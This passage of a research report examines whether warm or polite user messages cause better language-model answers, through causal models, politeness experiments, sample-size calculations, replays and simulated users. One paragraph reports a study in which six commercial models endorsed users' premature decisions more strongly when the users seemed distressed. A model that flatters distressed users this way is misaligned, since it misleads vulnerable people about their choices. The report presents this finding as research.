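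If everyone were warm both times, the second answer would be good in 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% = 77% of cases. If everyone were neutral both times, the figure would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. The true benefit of staying warm is therefore 13 percentage points.

| Both messages | First answer | Conversations | Good second answers | Weight | Weighted conversations | Weighted good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
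| Warm | Good | 320 | 272 | 1.25 | 400 | 340 |
| Warm | Bad | 20 | 9 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| Neutral | Good | 60 | 48 | 5 | 300 | 240 |
| Neutral | Bad | 160 | 64 | 1.25 | 200 | 80 |

Comparing users who were warm twice with those who were neutral twice gives 82.6% against 50.9%, a gap of almost 32 points, which is more than double the true benefit. Adjusting for the first answer leaves only the five points from the second message, which misses most of the benefit.

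A marginal structural model describes the average outcome under each sequence of tones:

E[Q_2 if the tones were w_1, w_2] = b_0 + b_1w_1 + b_2w_2

Here w is 1 for a warm message and 0 for a neutral one, so the effect of staying warm is b_1 + b_2. Analysts usually estimate the model by weighting each conversation by the inverse of the probability of its tone, given what came before. Users had a 20% chance of being warm after a bad answer, so each one who was warm counts as five. After weighting, the groups have the same mix of first answers they would have had if the tone of the second message didn't depend on the first answer. Their success rates are 385 out of 500 and 320 out of 500, which are the correct 77% and 64%.

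A structural nested mean model gives the same answer by working backwards. The analyst first compares warm and neutral second messages that followed the same opening and first answer, and finds the five-point effect. Subtracting five points wherever the second message was warm gives the success rate we would expect if every second message had been neutral. That rate is 72% after a warm opening and 64% after a neutral one, so a warm opening adds eight points, and warmth in both messages adds 13.

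Ordinary methods can get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) invented data for 15,000 people in which taking a treatment twice reduced the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. In a simple comparison, treatment appeared to raise the risk from 39% to 51%, and after a standard adjustment, it appeared to make no difference. The correct method, which used the distribution of the confounder after each initial treatment, recovered the true figures.

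Mulder (2024) explains in *Structural Equation Modeling for Description, Prediction, and Causation* that these methods need fewer assumptions about the shape of each relationship than a full cross-lagged model. A structural nested model also suits a cause measured on a continuous scale, such as a warmth score. But both methods still require the analyst to measure every important confounder, which in a chat log means separating tone from content.

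The records also need overlap at every turn. In the example, someone who stayed warm after three bad answers in a row would have a weight of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, so a few unusually patient people could determine the result. Warmth also needs a specific definition. Mulder points out that people can quit smoking with pills, therapy or a friend's support, and that these may affect body weight differently. Similarly, adding "please", praising the last answer and sharing a joke may all raise a warmth score but have different effects.

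### A test case: the Ash chatbot

The closest study of an AI relationship over time is *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI trained for mental health support. Participants rated their working alliance with Ash using statements such as "I believe Ash understands what I am trying to accomplish." Higher alliance at week 2 predicted milder symptoms at week 6, with coefficients of −0.16 for depression and −0.15 for anxiety.

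Alliance explained 9% of the variation in depression outcomes, a correlation of about 0.3. This is close to the 0.278 found in adult psychotherapy, and it is just as ambiguous about cause. The study's model of two-week changes implies that depression scores fell about 2.8 points more in the first two weeks than in the next two. The average fell by about 4.7 points over six weeks, so by a rough calculation, about 3.4 of those points came before the week-2 alliance rating. People who already felt better may have rated Ash more highly and then stayed better.

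Adjusting for symptoms at week 2 would address this, but Hull and colleagues don't report doing so, and their figures match what a simple regression without it would give. They also found that alliance at week 2 predicted which of three patterns of improvement a person followed. Those patterns began at the start of the study, so they included some changes that had already happened when alliance was measured.

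Participants rated both alliance and symptoms at weeks 2, 4 and 6, which would allow a lagged within-person analysis, but the researchers don't report one. With only three alliance ratings per person, such an analysis would be very prone to dynamic panel bias. The study had no control group, about a quarter of participants were also seeing a therapist, and only 217 of the 299 completed the week-6 symptom questionnaires. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of the company.

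One result does fit the idea that users' traits reach a model through text. Ash had no access to the questionnaires, yet people with worse depression scores received a larger share of clinical content over the next two weeks, presumably because their messages revealed how they felt. A study of alliance and reply quality would have to adjust for severity of depression, because it changes both what Ash writes and how people feel about it.

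*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger group of 1,284 Ash users but measured alliance only twice, four weeks apart, with a single question. Users first answered it after their first session. People who used Ash more had higher alliance at week 4, even after adjustment for their first rating. Heavy use may have strengthened the bond, or a growing bond may have increased use over the same four weeks. The study included only people who completed both questionnaires, and they used the app on almost 18 of the 28 days on average, so it provides little evidence about people who were disappointed and left.

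Neither study tested whether a warmer user gets better replies. Alliance is the user's opinion of the relationship, which may not show in the tone of their messages. Milder symptoms are a benefit to the user, but they need not come from better replies. The transcripts Hull and colleagues had for 286 participants could be used to score the warmth of each user message and, separately, the quality of each reply.

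## Does a polite or rude prompt change the answer when the experimenter sets the tone?

An experimenter who sends a model the same question twice, once politely and once rudely, sets the tone before the model answers, so a good answer can't have caused the warmth. An easy task or a careful user can't explain a difference between the answers either, because both prompts contain the same question. No arrow leads into W_t, so the experimenter can measure the average of Q_t(warm) − Q_t(neutral) directly, without a lagged model.

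*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) adds one sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence, such as "I'm so frustrated right now", before or after a factual question. The question and its correct answer stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the added sentence.

Most of these experiments send a single prompt in a new conversation, where the model and user have no shared history, so the results concern polite messages, not rapport. The experiments also often use tones that are rare in practice. Shao and colleagues classed only 0.9% of their Claude conversations as rude and 0.4% as deferential. Their "blunt" category, by far the largest, includes bare requests with no softening language, which many experiments use as their neutral prompt. For most users, the useful comparison is therefore between a polite request and a bare one, although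 the best-known results compare politeness with insults.

### Early studies and a four-point gap

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that emotional stimuli can improve a model's performance. In 2024, Yin, Wang and colleagues tested politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese prompts. They concluded that rude prompts often made results worse, that very polite ones didn't reliably improve them, and that the best level of politeness varied by language.

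The earlier study's GPT-4 figures, quoted in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), show no steady trend. Across eight levels of politeness, accuracy was lowest at the third rudest (73.9%) and highest at the fourth rudest (79.1%). The rudest prompt scored 76.5% and the politest 75.8%.

Dobariya and Kumar's experiment suggested that rude prompts improve accuracy. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, then made versions of each question by adding opening phrases that ranged from very polite to very rude. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered every version ten times. Its average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

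The four-point difference is two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar reported that it was highly significant, but their test compared ten runs of the same 50 questions. The test shows that GPT-4o would probably score much the same if it answered those questions again, but not that rudeness would help with other questions.

If exactly two answers changed in a single run, and both were right only after the rude prompt, that would be very weak evidence that tone matters. If tone made no difference, each change would be equally likely to favour either tone, so both changes would favour the same tone half the time.

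Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a follow-up also called *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o the same 50 questions. This time it scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, so the four-point gap had almost disappeared. Very polite prompts had done significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 (80.8% against 82.2%) but did significantly better in 2026 (82.2% against 80.4%). Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain two significant results in opposite directions, so something else had probably changed, perhaps the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI was providing.

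### The same models with opposite results

The 2026 follow-up also used a larger set of 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. It added flattering and threatening prompts and told four models to reply with only a letter. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026) tested the same models on the same 570 questions, but used new opening phrases and told the models to show their reasoning.

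The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the neutral prompt, in percentage points.

| Model | Very polite, letter only | Very polite, with reasoning | Rude, letter only | Rude, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | −2.1 | −0.1 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | −1.6 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +1.7 | −1.8 | +1.6 | −3.0 |

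The apparent effect of rudeness reversed in all four models, and that of great politeness reversed in three. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, suggests that the link between tone and quality isn't stable across generations of models. Differences between generations can't fully explain these reversals, since the same models gave opposite results within a few months.

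Very polite and rude prompts also tended to differ from neutral in the same direction. In seven of the eight pairs in the table, both did better than neutral or both did worse. If courtesy itself mattered, we would expect one to do better and the other worse. The neutral prompt may explain this pattern, because it had no opening phrase in the first experiment and a 20-word instruction in the second.

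The July results also show how much accuracy varies when the prompts stay the same. GPT-4o's average accuracy for each of the seven tones ranged from 87.8% for neutral prompts to 89.0% for rude ones, a gap of 1.2 points. Its ten neutral runs alone ranged from 86.8% to 89.1%, a gap of 2.3 points. Someone who ran each tone only once could easily have found that neutral prompts did better than rude ones.

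Averaging ten runs removes much of this noise. If tone had no effect, the highest and lowest of seven such averages would differ by about half a point by chance. The actual gap is larger, so the wording probably did affect GPT-4o's score on these questions. But the gap is only about seven questions out of 570, and repeating the same questions can't show whether a different 570 would give a similar result.

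### How many questions would detect a two-point difference?

The calculation starts by comparing each question with itself. For question i, let d_i be the model's accuracy with a warm prompt minus its accuracy with a neutral one. If the model answers once in each tone, d_i is 1 when only the warm version is right, −1 when only the neutral version is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The estimated effect is the average of d_i over N questions, with a 95% confidence interval of approximately

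average ± 1.96 × s/√N

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experimenter needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ² ≈ 7.85 × s²/δ²

With one answer per tone, s² depends on how many answers change:

s² = b + c − (b − c)²

Here b is the share of questions the model gets right only with the warm prompt, and c is the share it gets right only with the neutral one. The effect is b − c.

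Kumar and Dobariya's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite give a realistic figure for b + c, although they compare rude prompts with neutral ones. The model got 25 questions right only with the neutral prompt. Its total score was 17 questions higher with that prompt, so it must have got 8 right only with the rude one. Tone therefore changed whether the answer was right in 33 of 570 cases, or 5.8%.

If the same share of answers changed in a new experiment with a true difference of two points, s² would be 0.058 − 0.02², or about 0.0575. The experiment would need 7.85 × 0.0575/0.02² questions, or about 1,130. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 4,500.

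With pairing, the experiment needs far fewer questions. If the experimenter used different questions for each tone, detecting a difference between 80% and 82% accuracy would take about 6,000 questions per tone. Most of the extra questions would be needed to average out differences in difficulty, which pairing removes.

With only 50 questions, a 5.8% rate of change would affect about three answers. Even if all three favoured the same tone, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. At least six answers would have to change, all in the same direction, for p to fall below 0.05.

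Repeating each question can help, but only up to a point. If d_i is an average over R runs,

s² = τ² + σ²/R

where τ² is how much the true effect of tone varies between questions and σ² is the random variation in a single comparison. More runs shrink only the second part. In the July experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same results every time, so nine of its ten runs added no information. More questions reduce both sources of error.

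The figure of 1,130 also holds only for a single comparison. An experimenter who tests six tones against neutral has six chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by six corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 1,740 questions.

### A larger test of three models

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, with 431 in science and 1,015 in the humanities. They asked each question ten times in very polite, neutral and very rude tones, and compared the answers question by question.

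Testing three pairs of tones for each model and subject gave 54 comparisons, of which four were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law. If tone had no effect, we would expect two or three significant results by chance. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, and Llama scored 3.2 points higher. GPT-4o mini also scored 2.1 points higher with neutral prompts than with very polite ones.

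When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects, the largest difference shrank from 3.2 points to 1.9, and they conclude that the effects fade. But pooling also makes the estimates more precise, and 3 of the 18 pooled comparisons were significant, a larger share than before pooling. In the strongest of these, Llama was 1.9 points more accurate in the humanities with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. The confidence interval (0.7 to 3.1 points) implies a p-value of about 0.0015, which would remain significant after correcting for all 18 comparisons. Very rude prompts therefore probably lowered Llama's accuracy in those subjects.

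For these models and this kind of question, very polite wording such as "would you be so kind" makes little or no difference to average accuracy. None of the six pooled comparisons between very polite and neutral prompts was statistically significant, and none showed a difference of more than 0.8 points. All six confidence intervals exclude a benefit of two points or more.

### Instructions hidden in the tone

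Changing a prompt's tone without changing anything else is hard. Kumar and Dobariya kept their opening phrases to similar lengths, but the rude one told the model not to "give any extra text" and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question "carefully". Those instructions could produce different answers even if the tone had no effect.

Replies to the rude prompt were often shorter. GPT-4o's replies averaged 223 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 270 after the neutral prompt. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude prompt and still did worse overall.

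On one physics question about a launch from a moving truck, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite took a shortcut after the rude prompt. It applied a standard formula, ignored the truck's speed and got the answer wrong in 435 tokens. After the neutral prompt, it worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and got the answer right. Kumar and Dobariya chose this example because the model did better with the neutral prompt, so it illustrates how a shortcut might cause a wrong answer but doesn't show how often this happens.

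In *Does being rude to AI work?*, Bennett (2026) tested polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models for the software company Arize AI. Hostile prompts at first seemed to produce shorter and therefore cheaper replies. Much of the saving disappeared when Bennett separated tone from instructions to be brief, so a user who wants a short answer can ask for one politely.

Two prompts with the same tone and instructions can give different results. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to grade how relevant passages were to search queries. They wrote three versions of the prompt at each of five levels of politeness. For five of the models, results varied more between versions with the same tone than between tones.

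One very deferential prompt reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human graders from 0.45 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Politeness-scoring software rated the other two deferential versions just as polite, but they caused no similar drop. If Zhang and Li had tested only the first version, they might have concluded that deference makes this model much worse. A good experiment therefore needs several phrasings of each tone as well as many questions.

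### Scoring answers without an answer key

Multiple-choice tests have clear right answers, but when people use AI to write, explain or advise, someone has to judge the quality of the result. A friendly prompt may draw a friendlier reply, which a judge may score higher even if the content is no better.

Tone can also change the standards of models that act as judges. In Zhang and Li's study, only DeepSeek V4 Flash responded consistently to tone. Both rude and very deferential instructions made it grade more strictly, and its agreement with human graders rose by about 0.05. Agreement rose because the model had been more lenient than the human graders, which doesn't show that it got better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. If the human graders had been lenient, the same change could have lowered its agreement.

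Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, randomly assigned people to be neutral or to express praise, anger or blame while working with GPT-4o. Each person asked for a public statement from a toy company whose product had caused health complaints, then sent two more messages asking the model to improve it. Raters who didn't know the assigned tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5.

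| Assigned tone | Average improvement | p-value compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 | 0.007 |
| Anger | 3.53 | 0.036 |
| Blame | 3.32 | 0.257 |
| Neutral | 2.84 | – |

This is the best experimental evidence here that praise can help, and random assignment means the quality of the first draft didn't determine the tone. But anger did almost as well, so warmth isn't a good explanation for the whole pattern. The p-values in the table are probably too small because they were calculated as if the 268 observations were independent, although they came from only 131 people. The overall test of the four tones allowed for this and was still significant (p = 0.007).

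Participants wrote their own messages, so their instructions may have changed along with the tone. Someone told to express pride or anger has to say what was good or bad about the draft, which could give the model useful feedback, while someone told to stay neutral might just ask for a better version. The results held after adjusting for message length, but messages of the same length can contain very different amounts of useful feedback. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of telling people to praise the model, including any change in what they ask for, rather than the effect of warm wording alone.

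Accuracy tests can also miss sycophancy, such as a model endorsing a premature decision more strongly because the user is distressed. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared neutral and distressed users in conversations about such decisions. Across six commercial models, the average strength of endorsement rose from 18.6 out of 100 for neutral users to 31.5 for distressed ones. The 324 conversations covered only three scenarios, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other decisions. Distress is also different from warmth or rudeness.

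### A study that also varied the history

*No Universal Courtesy* comes closer to testing rapport, because it varied the earlier conversation as well as the latest prompt. It collected 22,500 replies from five models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts ranged from friendly requests to insults, and each model received them with no earlier messages, after polite messages, and after impolite ones.

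The study reports that politeness improves quality by up to 11%. The closest match in its detailed results is Llama 3 in English, which scored 10.6% higher after a polite conversation history than after an impolite one. That result covers only one model in one language, and it reflects the tone of the history rather than the prompt. Because it compares politeness with rudeness, it also doesn't show how much politeness adds to a neutral conversation. Llama scored 4.2% higher with a polite history than with no history.

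The tone of the prompt itself had no statistically significant effect in English (p = 0.211). Plain commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement" had the highest average score, 0.628 out of 1, compared with 0.595 for friendly requests. In Spanish, blunt challenges scored significantly higher than friendly requests. In Hindi, neither the prompt's tone nor the history had a significant effect.

Conversation history did have a significant effect in English (p = 0.019). Averaged over the models, replies scored about 0.03 higher after polite messages than after impolite ones. The advantage of a polite history over no history wasn't significant (p = 0.086).

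Each score is an average of eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability, conciseness and the reply's similarity to the user's earlier messages. The scores don't measure whether the answer was correct. A useful explanation of physics is unlikely to resemble insults, so the same reply could score lower after a rude history than after a polite one. The researchers found that impolite histories mainly reduced the similarity and grammar measures, so the scoring method could have produced part of the effect. A replay that changed only the tone of an earlier message and then checked whether the final answer was correct would avoid this problem.

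## What does replaying a conversation with one message changed show?

In a replay, researchers load a recorded conversation with a language model up to a chosen message, change that message and have the model answer again. They can, for example, word the same message more warmly and see how the response changes. A therapist can't take a patient back to the middle of a session to make this comparison.

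To test warmth, researchers would stop a real conversation at turn t and write a warm and a neutral version of the user's message, with the same request and information in both. The model would answer each version many times, because it chooses its words partly at random. A judge who didn't know which version had produced which reply would then score them all. For conversation i, the estimated effect is

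D_i = average score after the warm version − average score after the neutral version

If 15 of 20 replies to the warm version are good and 13 of 20 replies to the neutral version are good, D_i is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. The average of D_i over many conversations estimates the effect of interest, Q_t(warm) − Q_t(neutral).

Differences between tasks or users can't explain the result, as in the single-prompt experiments, and neither can the conversation's history, since it is also the same. Researchers can also create situations that are rare in logs, such as a friendly message straight after a failure. The main remaining risk is that the rewrite changes more than the tone.

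### Controls for a change in tone

The table shows four versions of one message. The last two are both 18 words long.

| Version | User's message |
|---|---|
| Original | Login is still broken. Fix it but don't touch the database. |
| Neutral paraphrase | Login still fails. Fix that, and leave the database alone. |
| Warm | Thanks for sticking with this! Login still fails. Could you please fix that, and leave the database alone? |
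| Neutral, matched length | This is the same project. Login still fails. The next step: fix that, and leave the database alone. |

Without an unedited replay, which sends the original message again, researchers might compare the new replies with the recorded one and mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the edit. The risk is greater if they picked conversations that went badly. If a model gets a task right half the time, rerunning its recorded failures would fix about half of them. Setting the model's randomness to its minimum doesn't eliminate this variation. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues ran 60 selected edits three times each at that setting, and only 43 had the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) every time.

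A neutral paraphrase shows the effect of rewording a message without changing its tone. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had a model predict Reddit users' opinions of AI systems from 1,821 discussions, then rewrote another person's last message in each discussion. Adding supportive arguments shifted the predictions by 44.8% on average, while a paraphrase shifted them by 4% in the other direction. If paraphrasing changed answer quality by even a few points, it could hide or be mistaken for the small effects of tone found in single-prompt tests.

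Warm messages tend to be longer, so the replay needs to control for length. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that adding neutral clarifications to a conversation lowered accuracy by 4.43 percentage points, although the task and the correct answer stayed the same. This shows that harmless-looking text can affect the result, though the test added whole turns rather than a few extra words.

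The remaining check is that the content hasn't changed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a strict version for edits that replace one detail of a request, in which a model rejected any edit that added or deleted other material, such as changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends". Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, rewrote cooperative messages as impatient or hostile ones, then used a model to check that they still matched the task and included everything needed to complete it.

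Warmth is hard to change on its own because praise often contains information. "Great, the first half works" also identifies the half that the model should leave alone. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B puzzles with no solution and repeatedly rejected its answers. Adding reassuring lines to the user's messages cut the average frustration expressed in its replies from 4.3 to 2 on a ten-point scale. But one of those lines was "whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins", which also hints that the puzzle may have no solution and could have caused part of the drop. The scale also measured emotional language, not the quality of the reasoning.

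Keeping the judge blind also takes care, because a reply that begins "You're so welcome!" reveals the tone of the message before it. Researchers could remove such pleasantries before scoring, or use tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs.

### Rewriting board-game players' questions

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, used replays to test a pattern in their logs. They had 139 people solve a Connect Four puzzle and 111 solve an Othello puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, then similar puzzles without help. The assistant received the best next move and a picture of the board whatever the player wrote.

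In the Othello logs, the assistant was much more likely to name a move when players asked for one outright. Players who asked outright more often scored higher with the assistant's help and lower without it. But players chose their own questions, so the state of the game or the earlier conversation could have caused the difference in the assistant's replies.

For the replays, a model rewrote messages that players had sent during the game, while the conversation history, the board and the assistant stayed the same. It changed "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?", and "What would you recommend now?" to "How did b7 turn out?" The assistant answered both versions, and the researchers recorded whether each reply named the best move or described the board.

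| Change to the player's message | What the reply did | Pairs | Original message | Rewritten message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the next move → asking about the last one | Described the board | 32 | 16% | 94% |
| Suggesting a move → asking for one | Named the best move | 149 | 46% | 94% |
| Asking for a move → suggesting one | Named the best move | 132 | 94% | 74% |

Larger sets of messages gave similar results. The researchers rewrote 343 suggestions as requests. In 155 cases, the assistant named the best move only after the request, and in 10 cases, only after the original suggestion.

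The effects in the last two rows differ in size. Turning suggestions into requests closed the whole 48-point gap between the two kinds of original message, but turning requests into suggestions closed only 20 points of it. The assistant may have been more likely to name a move in the situations where players asked for one. Or the rewritten suggestions may have differed from real ones, since "is a7 the best move then?" still invites a direct answer. A study of warmth should therefore edit messages in both directions. Making warm messages neutral estimates how warmth affected the results of people who were friendly, and making neutral messages warm estimates how it might affect everyone else's.

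The researchers repeated two of the edits with other assistants, using the same messages, boards and histories.

| Assistant | Described the board, after changing the question from the next move to the last one | Named the best move, after changing a suggestion to a request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
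| Gemma 4 31B | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

All eight changes were statistically significant and in the expected direction. Their sizes varied widely, so a replay on one model may be a poor guide to the size of the effect on another.

These edits changed what the player asked for, not how warmly they asked. A question about the last move calls for a different answer from a question about the next one, so a large effect is unsurprising. The researchers also measured the type of reply, not its quality. The study shows that changing one message can isolate an effect, but it doesn't estimate the effect of warmth. The 78-point effect was obvious in 32 pairs, whereas the earlier calculation for single prompts suggests that detecting a two-point effect of tone would take about 1,130 pairs.

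### Replacing the model's earlier answers

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and kept the user's messages fixed. In the original conversations, a simulated user gave each of five models 627 tasks, including coding, mathematics and database queries, revealing each task one piece at a time.

Scores rose by an average of 0.027 across 2,973 conversations (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), but the effect varied widely by task. They rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling the right software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. Where answers were either right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these answers would have changed in an unedited replay too, but the opposite results on different tasks suggest that earlier replies can contain useful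 work as well as mistakes.

Shortening the conversation didn't cause the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised them by 0.068. Length was matched in words rather than tokens, so the match was approximate.

To find out which replies mattered, the researchers chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time, and the model rewrote everything after it. At least one replacement improved the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%).

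That figure could partly reflect chance, because there were about six edits per conversation and the researchers had picked conversations that had gone badly. If merely rerunning a conversation improved its score 10% of the time, about 47% of conversations would show at least one improvement in six independent attempts, even if editing did nothing.

Comparing the edited replays with unedited ones is a fairer test. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 edits, 57 raised the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference. Some earlier replies therefore affected the final score even though the user's words stayed the same, but most had no detectable effect.

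So the quality of the first answer does affect the quality of the second (Q_1 → Q_2) in at least some conversations. An analyst who adjusted only for task difficulty could still find a false effect of warmth, because a good first answer can both prompt the user's thanks and improve the second answer.

### When the user would have reacted differently

For the reply straight after an edited message, the user's reaction doesn't matter because the user hasn't reacted yet. From the next turn on, there are two different effects to estimate. The direct effect keeps the user's later messages as recorded, so a change in tone can reach later answers only through the text already in the conversation, including the model's own replies. The total effect also includes the user's response to those replies:

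Direct: W_1 → Q_1 → Q_2

Through the user: W_1 → Q_1 → user's next message → Q_2

Suppose a warm opening raises the chance of a good first answer by 10 percentage points, and a good first answer raises the chance of a good second one by 20 points if the user's next message stays the same. If the opening affects the second answer only through the first, it raises the chance of a good second answer by a tenth of 20 points, or 2 points. But users who get a bad first answer may explain the problem in more detail. If that raises their chance of a good second answer by 15 points, the advantage of a good first answer shrinks to 5 points, and the total effect of the warm opening falls to half a point. If good answers instead led users to write better messages, the total effect would be larger than 2 points.

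A user's recorded messages can also stop making sense in a replay. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, give the example of a user who corrects a coding agent for committing a change (saving it to the project's history) too early. If the agent waits during the replay, the correction no longer applies.

### What simulated users can add

A simulated user is a model that plays the user's part, so it can write a new message that fits the new reply. Kim and colleagues built simulators from 89 recorded coding sessions. For each session, a model listed what the user wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. To test whether the simulators adapted, the researchers told one agent to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win, on a score that combined success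 with how few messages the user had to send.

The simulators still made mistakes. In 52.2% of 178 replays, the simulated messages included requests for extra work that the real user had never made. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

Simulators seem particularly unreliable at reproducing users' warmth. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. The simulators were also less accusatory than people and changed their approach more often. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people, but did better with most general-purpose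 simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. If simulated users stay pleasant when real ones would lose patience, an experiment that uses simulators will miss much of the effect of bad answers on users' tone.

The choice of model to simulate the user can matter more than the effect under study. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulation can also reverse a pattern seen in real users. Li, Bianchi and colleagues simulated whole conversations with Othello players before they turned to single-message replays. Real players who explained their thinking in a message were less likely to get a direct answer from the assistant, but simulated players who did so were more likely to get one.

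A simulator can still show what would happen if users behaved a certain way. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) made simulated users more likely to lose their temper as failures and delays mounted, and checked that these users still gave the agent all the information it needed. On booking tasks, impatience lowered Llama 3.1 70B's success rate from 62.6% to 47.5%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 92.7% to 90.7%.

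All five agents in Shim and colleagues' study apologised much more to impatient users. The researchers suggest that apologising used up some of the agents' limited steps and may have made users angrier. A replay with fixed messages would miss this feedback loop. However, the researchers wrote the rule that failure leads to anger, so the experiment can't show how often real users get angry when an agent fails.

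A simulator might do better if its rule for changing tone came from real conversations. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to persuasion in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They recorded how people's beliefs changed after each message and built a simulator that tracked its own beliefs explicitly. A model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving this simulator 81.3 out of 100, an ordinary one 64.7 and real people 80.0. A simulator of warmth could track the user's mood in the same way, but researchers would first have to measure the effect of good and bad answers on mood.

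### An experiment that separates the explanations

Researchers could separate the possible explanations by controlling both the first answer and the user's response to it. They would take a set of real requests, obtain one good and one bad answer to each, and follow each answer with a warm message in one version and a cold (curt but not insulting) message in another. The second request would be the same in all four versions, and the user's message would never reveal whether the first answer was right. The model would answer the second request many times in each version.

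The table gives invented results, as the percentage of second answers that are good.

| If the only thing happening is that… | Good answer, warm reply | Good answer, cold reply | Bad answer, warm reply | Bad answer, cold reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth improves the next answer | 75 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| Good answers make users warmer | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Easy tasks produce both warmth and good answers | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
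| Tone and quality both decline over time | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Earlier answers affect later ones | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Earlier answers matter, and warmth helps the model recover from a bad one | 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

The effect of warmth is the average of the two differences between warm and cold replies. It is 10 points in the first row, 5 in the last and zero in the others. Reverse causation, task difficulty and drift produce no effect here because the researchers, not the users, chose the tone.

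Further comparisons could tell those three apart. If difficulty matters, the figure might be 90% for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones in every column. If quality declines over time, the figures would be lower for conversations that researchers stopped later. Testing whether good answers make users warmer requires giving real people good or bad answers at random, as Jones and colleagues did in their advisor experiments.

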